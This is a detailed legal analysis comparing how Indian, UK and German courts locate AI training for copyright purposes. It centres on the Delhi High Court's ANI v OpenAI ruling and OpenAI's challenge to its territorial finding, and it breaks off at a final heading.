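# Where AI training happens in copyright law: OpenAI's challenge in India compared with UK and German rulings

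## The three cases and the places where AI training happens

Copyright is the owner's right to decide who may copy a work. Each country grants that right under its own statute, but AI companies rarely work in only one country. A developer can collect news articles from Indian websites, store them on servers in the United States, train a model there and sell access to it in Delhi or London. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), raises the question of whether publishers can sue wherever people use a chatbot, or only where its maker built and trained the model.

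Courts in three countries have answered parts of the question of where AI training happens. In *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), the Delhi High Court held provisionally that Indian copyright law can apply to training on American servers. On 21 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked for that finding to be removed. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of Justice in London dealt with an image generator for which there was no evidence of training in the UK. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics. The rulings are hard to compare directly because "training" commonly refers to several separate acts, which can happen in different countries.

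### One article in six steps

Suppose ANI, the Indian news agency that brought the Delhi case, posts a story on its website, and a year later a ChatGPT user reads an answer that draws on it. Six steps lead from the story to the answer.

1. Access. A crawler, which is an automated program that requests web pages, asks the website for the story. Two machines take part, the crawler and the website's server, and they may stand in different countries. The developer may not have sent the crawler at all. As the Delhi High Court noted, web text for training usually comes from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Somebody else then did the accessing, earlier and perhaps from a third country.

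2. Transmission. The server sends the text to the machine that asked for it. This step can straddle a border, since it begins where the server is and ends where the recipient is.

3. Storage in a dataset. The developer saves the text alongside billions of other words, and filters the collection for quality and safety. OpenAI's position in Delhi is that it stores and processes its training data on servers in the United States.

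4. Training. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into numbers. The model then predicts missing or following words, over and over, and after each comparison with the original text the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the next prediction comes out a little better. All of this happens wherever the processors are, which need not be where the engineers sit.

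5. Storage of the finished model weights. The weights are the numbers that training leaves behind, and they determine what the model will answer. They form a file, and a developer can keep that file on its own servers or publish it for anyone in the world to download.

6. Answer. A user types a question and the model computes a reply. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT the computation may run in one country while the text appears on a screen in another. With a downloaded model both happen on the user's own computer.

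The steps in developing and offering an AI model can take place in different countries, as they did for Stable Diffusion, the image generator in the London case. Stability AI, the company behind it, is English. Its training data came from LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, whose dataset LAION-5B held 5.85 billion pairs of web addresses and captions. Training on the pictures required downloading each one from its address. On Stability's account, recorded by the High Court of Justice, this happened on a cluster of rented Amazon computers outside the UK, which stored the pictures and then made temporary copies of them in the processors' memory. Researchers from a Munich university group had access to that cluster over the internet. People in the UK and elsewhere could then download the weights of the early versions. For those who didn't want to install the model, a web service called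 DreamStudio ran it on computers outside the UK.

So step 3 can be split between organisations, with one compiling a list of addresses and another making the copies. LAION's registration in Hamburg also doesn't settle where its computers were, because Stability had given it access to the same Amazon cluster. An act could be located at a company's seat, where its engineers work or where its machines are, and in this case those were in different countries.

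### Copying before, during and after training

All three cases centre on reproduction, which means making a copy of a work, including storing it electronically. The law reserves this act to the copyright owner. Saving an article in a dataset (step 3) is the clearest example. Training (step 4) makes further copies that last only briefly. OpenAI and ANI disagree about whether anything before step 3 counts as reproduction. OpenAI argues that merely accessing content does not breach copyright, and ANI replies that training starts with taking content from its website in India.

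ANI pleads two kinds of infringement. Its training claim is that OpenAI copied and stored its works to train a model, and its output claim is that ChatGPT's answers reproduce those works. The alleged infringement happens at the servers in the training claim and at the user's screen in the output claim, and a claimant can win one claim and lose the other. OpenAI relied on this distinction in Delhi, arguing that ANI had joined two separate causes of action and had to establish the court's jurisdiction over each.

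Step 5 fits neither claim neatly. Model weights are not a collection of articles, and the judge in London described Stable Diffusion as a model that stores no training data and needs none to run, though its output depends indirectly on that data. Yet a model can retain particular passages in a form from which it can reproduce them, which lawyers and engineers call memorisation. This is more likely when a passage is repeated in the training data. ANI's counsel told the Delhi court that OpenAI itself admits to verbatim reproduction where the same content recurs many times in the training data, and added that a news agency's reports are especially exposed because subscribers publish them on their own sites. Memorisation also affects where a copy exists, because if the weights contain a copy of an article, that copy is present wherever the weights are stored, however far away the training was.

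An answer can also resemble an article because of retrieval at query time (retrieval-augmented generation), rather than training. The system fetches outside pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question, in effect returning to step 1 after training has ended. A close match between an answer and an ANI story is therefore weak evidence that the model memorised the story. According to the law firm CMS's summary of the Delhi ruling, the judge provisionally attributed the answers in evidence to retrieval rather than memorisation, and did not regard them as substantial reproductions of ANI's articles.

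### Territoriality, and three questions that are easy to confuse

Territoriality is the principle that a country's copyright law covers only acts done in that country. Under the Berne Convention, a treaty that nearly every country has joined, an article first published in Delhi also has copyright in the United States under US law and in the United Kingdom under UK law. The owner has separate rights in each country, and the place of the copying decides which of them the copier may have infringed. Copying an Indian article onto an American server therefore raises an obvious claim under US law, subject to US exceptions, but it is harder to say whether it also raises one under Indian law.

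The Delhi judge, Justice Amit Bansal, accepted without reservation that the Indian Copyright Act has no force outside India. The argument is about how to apply that principle to a sequence of acts that begins in India and ends abroad.

News reports often mix up that argument with two others. One is about jurisdiction, a court's power to hear the case, which depends largely on who the parties are. Indian law lets a copyright owner sue where the owner lives or does business, and ANI has its registered office in Delhi. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT to users there. On those facts, the Delhi High Court provisionally held that it could hear the suit, regardless of where the servers were. Stability AI is incorporated in England and Wales, so it could not object that the London court was foreign.

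The applicable law is the law a court uses to decide a dispute. It is usually the law of the country whose court is hearing the case (the forum), but it can be another country's. In the Getty trial, an English judge decided the infringement claims under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 but had to interpret photographers' licence agreements under New York law.

A court considers the place of the act only after settling jurisdiction and applicable law. It asks whether something the chosen statute prohibits happened within that statute's territory. A claimant can succeed on the first two questions and still fail on this one, as Getty Images did with its training claim. Getty sued an English defendant in an English court under a UK statute, but had no evidence that anyone trained the model in the UK.

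Professor Arul George Scaria, whom the Delhi court appointed as an independent adviser, also treated jurisdiction and territoriality as separate questions. He submitted that the court had jurisdiction over OpenAI, but that OpenAI was right on territoriality because access to data from India does not bring training abroad under the Indian Act. The court's other adviser, the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan, agreed about jurisdiction and disagreed only about where the act took place. He thought the court should look at access, transmission and storage together.

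The distinctions are easier to see with printed books. A printer abroad makes unauthorised copies of a British novel, and a London wholesaler imports them for sale. An English court can hear a claim against the wholesaler because it is based in London, and the claim is under UK law. The printing took place abroad, so the UK statute doesn't cover it as an act of reproduction. The importing took place in the UK, and it counts as secondary infringement, which means dealing in an infringing copy rather than making one, if the wholesaler knew or had reason to believe that the copies were infringing. Since the copies were made abroad, the statute applies a hypothetical test, under which they are infringing if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty Images based the surviving part of its copyright case on that test, with the model weights in place of the books.

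The question in the Reuters story, "Can publishers sue?", is wider than OpenAI's challenge in Delhi. As Reuters describes it, the November filing concerns only the training claim and where the act took place, rather than jurisdiction, as the question suggests. If OpenAI wins, ANI could still ask an Indian court to rule on what ChatGPT shows to users in India, but Indian publishers could lose the means of challenging steps 3 and 4 at home.

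### The three cases

None of the three rulings is final, and the one from Delhi is not even a ruling after trial.

ANI's suit against OpenAI first came before the Delhi High Court on 19 November 2024. On 24 July 2026 Justice Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the trial. The decision on where training happened depended on steps 1 to 3, which the judge treated as one chain beginning in India. ANI still lost the application because the judge thought the training was covered by fair dealing, the Indian exception that permits fair use of a work for listed purposes including private use and research. Both conclusions are prima facie findings, meaning they were made provisionally before trial and do not decide the case, and the main suit continues.

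Each side has since gone back to court over the part it lost. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal Against Denial Of Interim*, reported that the court issued notice on ANI's appeal on 15 September. OpenAI filed its own appeal in November, with a hearing due on 5 December, according to Reuters, which owns 26% of ANI and says it has no part in running the agency. OpenAI has reason to appeal even though it won. The fair dealing finding protects it at present, but if ANI managed to overturn that finding, the finding that Indian law applies would leave the company exposed.

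In London, Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Getty Images had dropped its training claim by then, so the copyright decision depended on step 5, whether weights that came into the UK from abroad were an infringing copy. The judge held that they were not. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, attributes that result to the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of the pictures.

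That decision is under appeal. On 16 December 2025 the High Court of Justice, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), gave Getty Images permission to challenge it because no court had yet considered how the phrase "infringing copy" applies to an AI model. *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists the appeal as pending. The judge also dismissed the abandoned training claim in December 2025. The order records that Getty Images had given the claim up, so that nobody "in the UK or elsewhere" could later suggest that the court had ruled on it. The London case is therefore not authority that training abroad is lawful.

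The Munich Regional Court ruled on 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics, and the court granted an injunction. The decision depended on steps 5 and 6, because the court found that the models had memorised lyrics from the training data and that this led to reproduction. ANI's lawyers cited the ruling in Delhi. OpenAI's appeal was still open at the end of July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the German music site laut.de, reported that the same court had ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The Suno judgment is not final either.

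## How the Delhi court applied Indian law to training abroad

When ANI's suit first came up in November 2024, the Delhi High Court framed four questions on the application for an interim injunction. Three concerned infringement and fair dealing. The fourth was whether Indian courts had jurisdiction, given that OpenAI's servers were in the United States. This question mixed the court's power to hear the suit with the reach of the Copyright Act, 1957.

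After 21 hearing dates, Justice Bansal (2026), in *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. v. Open AI OpCo LLC*, divided the fourth question into two: whether the court could hear ANI's suit, and whether the Act could apply to training that OpenAI said took place on servers outside India. He answered both in paragraphs 43 to 55 of the 275-paragraph judgment. The law firm AZB & Partners, in *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), wrote that this was the first time an Indian court had examined how the rules on territorial jurisdiction apply to cross-border AI training. With no Indian decision on AI training to follow, the judge relied on one case about a children's story app and another about a messaging service.

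### The court's power to hear the suit

Under the general rule in Section 20 of India's Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff may sue where the defendant lives or carries on business, or where the cause of action (the facts that give rise to the claim) arises in whole or in part. Section 62(2) of the Copyright Act also lets copyright owners sue where they themselves are located. Bhat (2016), in *Blueberry Books & Ors. vs Google India Pvt. Ltd & Ors*, quoted the Supreme Court's explanation that distance from the competent court should not deter an owner from suing. The Supreme Court also limited this option by requiring an owner whose head office is in the place where the cause of action arose to sue there, rather than at the location of a distant branch office.

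ANI satisfied both provisions. Its Delhi office was enough for section 62(2). For section 20, the judge pointed to ChatGPT's users in Delhi and to the answers that ANI complained of. He treated those answers as generated in India, in response to ANI's prompts, and did not discuss where OpenAI's computers had produced them.

OpenAI also relied on ChatGPT's terms of use, under which users accept the jurisdiction of the San Francisco courts. ANI replied that infringement does not depend on a contract with the infringer, and that a contract can't waive the owner's rights under section 62. Justice Bansal did not mention the terms of use in his reasons on jurisdiction. Nor did he apply the "purposeful availment" test from an earlier Delhi case, under which a court considers whether a website's operator deliberately sought business in the forum. The lawyers had argued about that test at some length,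 but it was unnecessary because ANI's office was enough to give the court jurisdiction.

OpenAI's demand that ANI establish jurisdiction over each claim separately is weak under section 62(2), because ANI's office is in Delhi whichever claim it brings. But an owner's address doesn't show where someone copied the owner's work. To let the training claim proceed, the judge also had to address whether the Act covers training abroad.

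### From ANI's website to the American servers

Most of the judge's reasoning on this point is in paragraph 51. He described the storage of ANI's works on US servers as the "terminal step" in a series of events that begins with accessing the works from India and continues with sending them abroad. His adviser, Adarsh Ramanujan, had urged this view. The judge accepted the Act's territorial limit but thought it did not help OpenAI, because nothing in the Act requires a court to examine only the last step. He added that OpenAI's argument would let infringers evade Indian copyright law by moving that step to a foreign server. For these reasons, he found the argument prima facie untenable.

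This chain-of-events reasoning starts with "access from India", which is partly a question of fact. The phrase could mean that the works were Indian, that ANI's web server was in India, or that a crawler was operating there. Paragraphs 43 to 55 contain no finding on the location of ANI's web server or of any crawler, and a news site can be hosted in another country. If the stories came from Common Crawl, the transmission to OpenAI may have been between two machines in the United States. Later in the judgment, Justice Bansal recorded that OpenAI did not dispute copying material freely available on ANI's website, but that does not establish the route the text took.

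The judge's next premise was that the Act does not require a court to cut the chain, but he cited no provision that requires a court to join the links either. Section 14 of the Act defines copyright as a list of acts reserved to the owner, and under section 51 a person infringes by doing one of them without a licence. For a literary work, the acts he quoted include reproducing it in any material form, including storing it electronically, and performing it or communicating it to the public, but not accessing it. Later in the judgment, when he considered infringement, he identified storage as the act of reproduction, and by his own description the storage took place in the United States. The links he placed in India were therefore not the ones he identified as reproduction, and OpenAI relies on this in its challenge.

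There is still a case for looking at the steps together. For the developer, copying a web page is a single request that produces both the transmission and the stored file, often in less than a second. It seems artificial to count only the last instant, especially when the developer can choose where it happens by choosing where to rent a computer.

The judge's concern about evasion explains why a court might want the Act to cover foreign storage, but it is weaker evidence that Parliament wrote the Act that way. He also assumed part of what he was trying to show, since storing articles abroad infringes Indian copyright only if Indian law covers that storage. He made no finding that OpenAI, an American company, had put its servers in the United States to avoid Indian copyright. He also had no evidence about how far developers could use foreign servers this way, which is a wider policy question.

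### Blueberry Books and the American downloads

The judge introduced his view with *Blueberry Books*, an appeal that two judges of the Delhi High Court decided in 2016. Blueberry, a Delhi publisher, had released a series of children's books called *Moral Stories*. In February 2012 it found four of the stories in Story Time for Kids, an app carried by several app stores. It sued the app's designer along with Google, Amazon and other companies.

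Amazon asked to be removed from the suit. It said its app store served only customers in the United States and that technical filters enforced the restriction. There had been 33 downloads, all in the United States, for about $25 in total. The first judge agreed and removed Amazon because Blueberry had shown no infringing transaction in India.

The appeal judges put Amazon back in the case. Justice Bhat wrote that it was "undeniable" that the Copyright Act applies territorially, but concluded that this alone did not prevent the court from hearing the case. Blueberry was based in Delhi, Amazon did business there, and section 20 does not require that business to be the activity the plaintiff complains of. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that Amazon was right about where the downloads took place. Amazon remained free to raise its defences later.

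This is good authority for hearing ANI's suit in Delhi, but it offers much less support for applying the Act to copies in America. Justice Bansal quoted a passage about Amazon's argument that the Act did not apply to infringements in the United States, but the appeal judges did not reject that argument as a matter of law. They objected that it depended on Amazon's own account of its filters and download figures, which Blueberry contested. They said that accepting one side's account before trial would permanently deny the other side its rights. They did not decide what would have followed if a trial had confirmed that every download took place in the United States.

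In ANI's case the location of the copies was not in doubt in the same way. OpenAI told the court that nobody disputed that the training took place abroad, and Justice Bansal's own chain of events ends on US servers. Evidence at trial could show how the articles got there, but it is unlikely to change where the servers were. OpenAI had itself cited *Blueberry Books* for the proposition that the Act does not apply outside India, which the appeal judges in that case had accepted. A later judge can take from their decision that a court should be slow to dismiss a claim for lack of territorial connection before it has heard the evidence.

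### Neetu Singh and the Telegram channels

The other precedent concerns Neetu Singh, who writes textbooks and lectures for people sitting India's competitive examinations, including those for government and bank jobs. Anonymous users of the messaging service Telegram were sharing her books and charging for her videos. The court ordered Telegram to take the channels down, but the operators kept opening new ones. One channel came back the day after Telegram blocked it, and another changed only the last digit of its address.

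She therefore asked the court to make Telegram disclose who the operators were. Telegram replied, among other things, that the information was on servers in Singapore and that Singapore's data protection law allowed only a court there to order its release. Amit Sibal, the senior advocate who made this argument for Telegram, later led OpenAI's defence against ANI.

In *Neetu Singh & Anr. v. Telegram FZ LLC & Ors* (2022), Justice Prathiba Singh ruled that Telegram, which had millions of users in India, could not escape the orders of Indian courts by keeping its servers elsewhere. She added that in an age of cloud computing, "conventional concepts of territoriality cannot be strictly applied". Justice Bansal quoted this passage and considered its reasoning fully applicable to OpenAI.

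The passage is broad, but the judge only had to decide whether to order a company to hand over information about people who were infringing copyright. By her account the infringement was continuing within India, and because the material was for Indian examinations, the operators and their devices were probably there too. Only the storage of data about them took place in Singapore, so she did not need to decide whether the Indian Act covers copying done there. She also noted that Singapore belongs to the Berne Convention, so its own law would protect the books and lectures there, which is the ordinary territorial view of protection abroad.

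Justice Bansal himself noted the relevant difference from the Telegram case, where the data was on foreign servers but the material was circulating within the Delhi court's jurisdiction. When he reached fair dealing, he found that OpenAI keeps its training data in a closed space, that only the models can use it, and that nobody outside can read or download it. He relied on those facts to call OpenAI's use "private". The same facts mean that the data does not circulate in India, and circulation there was what connected the Telegram case to India.

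A less prominent remark by Justice Singh comes closer to the chain-of-events reasoning. She said Indian law would take account of equipment in India from which a transmission originated, even if some of the infringers and their devices were abroad. Justice Bansal did not quote this remark, though it gives some support to the idea that the start of a transmission matters. The comparison is limited because the Telegram operators were sending out works they had no right to share. When a crawler requests a news story, the publisher's own web server sends the text, and ANI does not infringe its own copyright by sending it.

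### Tying the training to ChatGPT's answers

In paragraph 54, the judge gave a further reason. He was not inclined to separate the training claim from the output claim, because ChatGPT's answers depend on its training and appear in India. If the two claims belong together, the training claim is connected to the answers shown to users in India.

This makes sense given ANI's allegation that OpenAI's models memorised its articles during training and then repeated them to users. If ANI proved that, the copy in the training data and the copy shown to users would be two stages of one process.

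ANI's examples did not support the allegation. In paragraphs 82 to 84, Justice Bansal compared the publication dates of ANI's articles with the models' training cut-offs, the dates after which a model learns no new text. The cut-off was April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. The eight articles he listed by date appeared between 9 August and 30 September 2024. One was an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra after he won silver at that year's Olympics. Neither model could have learned it in training, so Justice Bansal provisionally attributed the answers to retrieval at query time.

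The examples in evidence therefore lack the connection that the judge relied on in paragraph 54. An answer that draws on a web page fetched in September 2024 does not show that OpenAI copied any ANI article for training, let alone where. The judge acknowledged the first point in paragraph 202, writing that ANI's pleading contained "no factual foundation" for a finding of infringement on the training claim. ANI had not identified any article that OpenAI had used in training. The claim survived because OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works, at least temporarily, while training its models.

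The order of the judgment may explain some of this. The judge decided jurisdiction first, since everything else depended on it, and at that stage courts tend to work from the plaintiff's allegations without testing them. Justice Bhat had taken the same approach in *Blueberry Books*, where he declined to hold a "mini-trial" on how the defendants were related. Paragraph 54 is therefore a respectable reason for hearing ANI's two claims in one suit. It is a weaker reason for applying the Act to the training, because whether the Act applies depends on where the training took place, even if ANI proves a link between the training and the answers.

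### A finding with two negatives

The judge used unusually cautious wording for his conclusion in paragraph 55. He wrote that, on a prima facie view, "it cannot be said at this stage" that the court lacks territorial jurisdiction or that the alleged infringement through training would involve applying the Act outside India.

With this double negative, the judge declined to rule out that the Act governs copies on American servers or that training abroad infringes Indian copyright, but he affirmed neither. He had gone further on jurisdiction, holding provisionally in paragraph 48 that the court would have the power to hear the suit.

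The finding can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, the question stays open until trial, when the parties can bring evidence about crawlers, web servers and the route that ANI's articles took. On the broad reading, which gives full weight to paragraph 51, the Act already covers a sequence of acts that starts in India, and a court that applies it to the whole sequence is not acting outside its territory. The Act would then apply, subject to its exceptions, to any foreign developer that trains on material from Indian websites.

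Paragraph 55 fits the narrow reading better, and so does paragraph 274, where Justice Bansal added that his observations were only for deciding the application and would have no bearing on the final outcome of the suit. But he had also called OpenAI's argument "untenable", a strong word for a question he was leaving open, and other claimants could quote it. OpenAI has an interest in removing the finding on either reading. Its November filing challenges only part of the July ruling, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026).

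### Storage, fair dealing and the refused injunction

After finding that the Act applied to the training claim, the judge held that storing a work electronically is reproduction, whether the storage is temporary or permanent. Parliament had amended the Act in 1994 to include electronic storage. Deleting the articles after training, or showing that it had stored them for a harmless purpose, would not help OpenAI unless an exception in section 52 applied.

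OpenAI relied on the exception for fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research". ANI objected that OpenAI is a business. Justice Bansal answered that Parliament had expressly limited other exceptions to non-commercial use, but not this one. ANI and Ramanujan also argued that only a human being can make private use of a work. The judge disagreed, reasoning that "personal" might refer to individuals but a company can also use something privately, and that OpenAI had kept the stored articles to itself. Ramanujan's further objection, that training may be private but its product is for the public, is harder to dismiss. The judge replied that research generally comes before an output and takes place in private, as when a chemist develops a drug, and that the public sees only the result.

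He treated machine learning as research by applying updating construction, the principle that courts read an old statute in light of later technology. India's Supreme Court had used it to admit expert evidence on typewriting under a statute of 1872, when typewriters were practically unknown.

The use also had to be fair. Indian courts have no single test of fairness, so the judge assembled three factors. He found that OpenAI had used ANI's works only for training, that ChatGPT was no substitute for a news agency, and that the technology had considerable public benefits. ANI had produced no evidence of lost market share or subscription revenue. The judge concluded, prima facie, that the storage was fair dealing and did not infringe.

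The fair dealing finding depends on the territorial one, since an exception in the Indian Act matters only if the Act applies. Had the judge accepted OpenAI's argument about territory, he could have disposed of the training claim without reaching section 52. He rejected it, and went on to find provisionally, in OpenAI's favour, that training of this kind is lawful in India. That finding is more useful to developers who train their models in India than to those who train abroad, because the former have no territorial defence. The judge gave the growth of language models developed in India as one reason for refusing the injunction.

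The output claim had the clearest connection with India, but it failed because ChatGPT's answers were not similar enough to ANI's articles. In the Chopra example, the only close match was part of a quotation, and the judge thought the copyright in those words probably belonged to the athlete's mother. ANI had obtained the quotation by asking ChatGPT to repeat "exactly" what she said. The judge distinguished *GEMA v OpenAI* partly because ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics verbatim in that Munich case without such prompting.

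The judge also thought that money could compensate ANI if it won at trial, because ANI had offered OpenAI a licence to its content for $7.5 million in October 2024. ANI could also have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its website at any time. An injunction, by contrast, might harm OpenAI in ways that damages could not repair, and it might also harm ChatGPT's millions of users in India.

ANI asked the court to order OpenAI to delete ANI's works, in whatever form OpenAI held them. OpenAI said that its training data was in the United States and that American law required it to preserve that data. Justice Bansal refused the injunction on other grounds, so he did not have to decide whether an Indian court should order a company to delete files in another country whose law requires the company to keep them.

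## OpenAI's argument that access in India is not copying in India

OpenAI's objection was originally broader than it is now. In its first reply to ANI's suit, before a hearing due in January 2025, it told the Delhi High Court that ChatGPT's servers and training data were outside India. It added that the court did not automatically have jurisdiction just because people in India could use the service, as Bar and Bench reported. That spring, its counsel argued that the Copyright Act did not apply because the data was abroad, according to Storyboard18's *ChatGPT data stored outside India, copyright act does not apply in ANI* (2025). In the document it filed on 21 November 2026, OpenAI challenges only one finding, that Indian law can cover the training claim, according to Reuters.

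### A challenge from the winning side

ANI had already appealed by then. *ANI Moves Delhi High Court Against Rejection Of Interim Relief In Copyright* (Thapliyal, 2026) reported the appeal on 8 September. A week later, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked OpenAI to respond and set the next hearing for 5 December. According to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026), ANI disputes the July findings that storing its reports for training did not appear to infringe copyright and that an injunction would harm both OpenAI and the public.

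Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*, reports ANI's argument that section 52 of the Act is a closed list of exceptions, and that Justice Bansal went beyond Parliament's wording when he applied the exception for private use and research to large-scale commercial use. ANI also asks why OpenAI pays the Financial Times and other publishers for training material if training is fair dealing anyway. The licences are ambiguous evidence, since a company might also pay to get behind a paywall, to show articles in its answers or to avoid a lawsuit. The point about Parliament's wording is more serious for OpenAI. If the appeal judges accept it, the company will need another defence to the training claim, most obviously the territorial argument.

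OpenAI may also be thinking of other claimants. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry, which represents record companies, intervened on ANI's side in Delhi. Their members could bring their own training claims, perhaps with better evidence than ANI, which had not identified any article in the training data. Even a provisional High Court finding that Indian law can apply would help them.

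The legal form of OpenAI's challenge is uncertain. Appeals usually come from the losing side, but OpenAI had no order against it and objected only to part of the reasoning behind an order it wanted to keep. Under Order 41, rule 22 of India's Code of Civil Procedure, a party responding to someone else's appeal may argue that the lower court should have decided a particular point in its favour, and may file a cross-objection to that finding even though it won overall. A separate appeal would be harder to justify, because the Code allows appeals against decrees and certain kinds of order, but not against a judge's reasons.

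Reuters called the document a filing and also referred to an appeal. It did not mention a cross-objection, but some details suggest the document was one. The Commercial Courts Act, which governs commercial suits such as ANI's, allows 60 days for an appeal, and OpenAI filed 120 days after the ruling. Reuters also gave 5 December as the date for "the appeal", the date the judges had already set for ANI's appeal. When ANI commented, it described the appeal as a test of the fair dealing exception, which is ANI's complaint, not OpenAI's. These details are not conclusive, because a court can excuse a late appeal, and a cross-objection has its own time limit of one month from service of the notice, which the court can extend. The label may matter little in practice, since under rule 22 a court can still decide a cross-objection if the other side withdraws its appeal.

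No report of the hearing had appeared as of 5 December 2026, so it is unclear whether the judges heard arguments or postponed the case.

If the judges start with fair dealing and agree with Justice Bansal, they can leave the territorial question for the trial. If they instead start with territory and agree with OpenAI, the training claim fails under Indian law whether or not training is fair dealing. Developers who train their models in India would then have only Justice Bansal's provisional view on fair dealing to rely on.

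The two challenges also face different standards of review. In *Wander v Antox* (1990), India's Supreme Court told appeal judges not to substitute their own discretion for that of the judge who granted or refused an interim injunction, unless that judge had acted arbitrarily or ignored settled principles. This rule helps OpenAI defend the refusal of the injunction, but it gives less protection to the finding on Indian law, because a statute's reach is mostly a question of law, not discretion.

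### The argument in five steps

OpenAI's submissions to Justice Bansal, together with Reuters' account of the November filing, amount to this argument:

1. The Copyright Act covers only acts done in India.
2. The restricted act in training, meaning the act that needs the owner's permission, is reproduction, which includes electronic storage.
3. Access to a work is not a restricted act.
4. OpenAI stored ANI's works, and trained its models on them, outside India.
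5. The training claim therefore falls outside the Act.

For the first step, OpenAI's counsel, Amit Sibal, relied on section 1(2), under which the Act "extends to the whole of India", and on section 62, which deals with where owners may sue. Other Indian statutes make the argument from section 1(2) more persuasive. The Information Technology Act, 2000 expressly applies to contraventions outside India, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 covers the processing of personal data abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India. Parliament has used such wording when it wanted a law to reach foreign computers, but the Copyright Act has nothing similar for copying. Justice Bansal accepted the first step in any case.

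The parties agree on the second step, because ANI itself defines its training claim as the copying and storage of its works. Justice Bansal's ruling that even temporary storage is reproduction went against OpenAI on infringement, but it helps the company on territory because it identifies the act that matters, and the location of the servers shows where that act took place.

The third step is well supported by the text, since section 14 does not reserve access to the owner. Someone who reads a pirated novel in a library has not infringed its copyright, though whoever printed it has. In 2012 Parliament made it an offence to break digital locks on protected works, but only where the person intends to infringe one of the owner's rights, so breaking a lock merely to gain access is not enough. ANI did not have to lock its website to keep its copyright, and its counsel was right to tell the court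 that public availability is not a licence. But opening a public web page does not require a licence, because it is not an act that copyright restricts.

The fourth step is a claim of fact. OpenAI wrote in its filing that "the training claim admittedly concerns acts occurring entirely outside the territory of India". "Admittedly" implies that ANI concedes the point. ANI may concede that the processors and storage were in the United States, but in a statement to Reuters, carried by The Express Tribune, it disputed that the acts occurred "entirely" outside India. Justice Bansal was also careful, when he framed the issue, to write that training takes place abroad "according to Open AI".

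The conclusion applies only to the training claim, so OpenAI does not need to deny that ChatGPT's answers reach users in Delhi. Paragraph 36 of the July judgment records Sibal's argument that jurisdiction over the answers does not extend to the training. He added that even if OpenAI had sought business in India, the purposeful availment test could not give an Indian court power over causes of action that arose outside the country.

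OpenAI's argument is stronger as a point about the reach of India's Copyright Act than as an objection to the court's power to hear the suit. If a shop in Delhi sells pirated discs pressed in another country, Indian law covers the sale but not the pressing. Justice Bansal declined to separate training from answers because the answers depend on the training, but the same reasoning would bring the foreign pressing under Indian law, since the sale depends on it.

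### ANI's reply and the advisers' disagreement

ANI answers that Indian law applies because OpenAI's training starts with taking content from ANI's website in India. But copying a web page, unlike taking a newspaper from a stand, removes nothing from its source. "Taking" could mean requesting the page, which happens partly in India but is not a restricted act. It could also mean making a copy, which is a restricted act, but the lasting copy appears on the machine that receives the page.

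ANI could argue instead that copying across a border is a single act, which a court may locate either where it begins or where it ends. Suppose a photographer in one country uses a long lens to photograph a page in a window across the border. The light comes from the page, but the photograph exists only in the camera, so the copying seems to take place on the photographer's side. This comparison favours OpenAI, but a web server, unlike the page, responds to a request, sends the text out and makes short-lived copies of its own in the process.

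ANI's counsel does not seem to have put the argument this way before Justice Bansal. The four points recorded for ANI on this issue, in paragraph 37, concern its office in Delhi, OpenAI's paying subscribers, its advertising in India and the terms of use. They include a general assertion that the alleged infringement took place within the court's jurisdiction, but do not describe how an article got from ANI's website to OpenAI's servers. The Digital News Publishers Association came a little closer by arguing that part of the cause of action arose in Delhi because works first published in India were being offered back to Indian users. That is also a reason for hearing the suit in Delhi, but it does not show where the copying took place.

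The chain-of-events reasoning came from Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the court's two advisers. According to paragraph 41 of the judgment, he argued from it only that the court did not lose jurisdiction over the training claim just because the training happened elsewhere. Justice Bansal used the same reasoning for the further question of whether the Act applies. It is less suited to that question, because a court can have good reason to hear a claim about the whole chain of events before deciding which parts of it a statute covers.

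Professor Arul George Scaria, the other adviser, cited *Blueberry Books* (the children's app case) and *Neetu Singh* (the Telegram case) only to show that the court could hear the suit. He supported OpenAI on the reach of the Act. In paragraph 42, he pointed out that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim in London because the training took place outside the UK. This is modest support, since Getty dropped the claim and the London court did not rule on it.

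Scaria's submission did not depend on where the crawlers were, because he accepted for the sake of argument that OpenAI accesses data from India and said that this makes no difference. Justice Bansal did not respond to this directly in his reasons. He relied on the two cases that Scaria had cited for jurisdiction, but used them to support a conclusion about territory that Scaria opposed. Scaria's reading fits the text of the Act better, since neither case decided that the Act covers copying done abroad. Ramanujan's approach describes more fully how a developer gets its data, which a trial judge would need to know to find out whether anyone made a copy in India along the way.

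### Short-lived copies made in India

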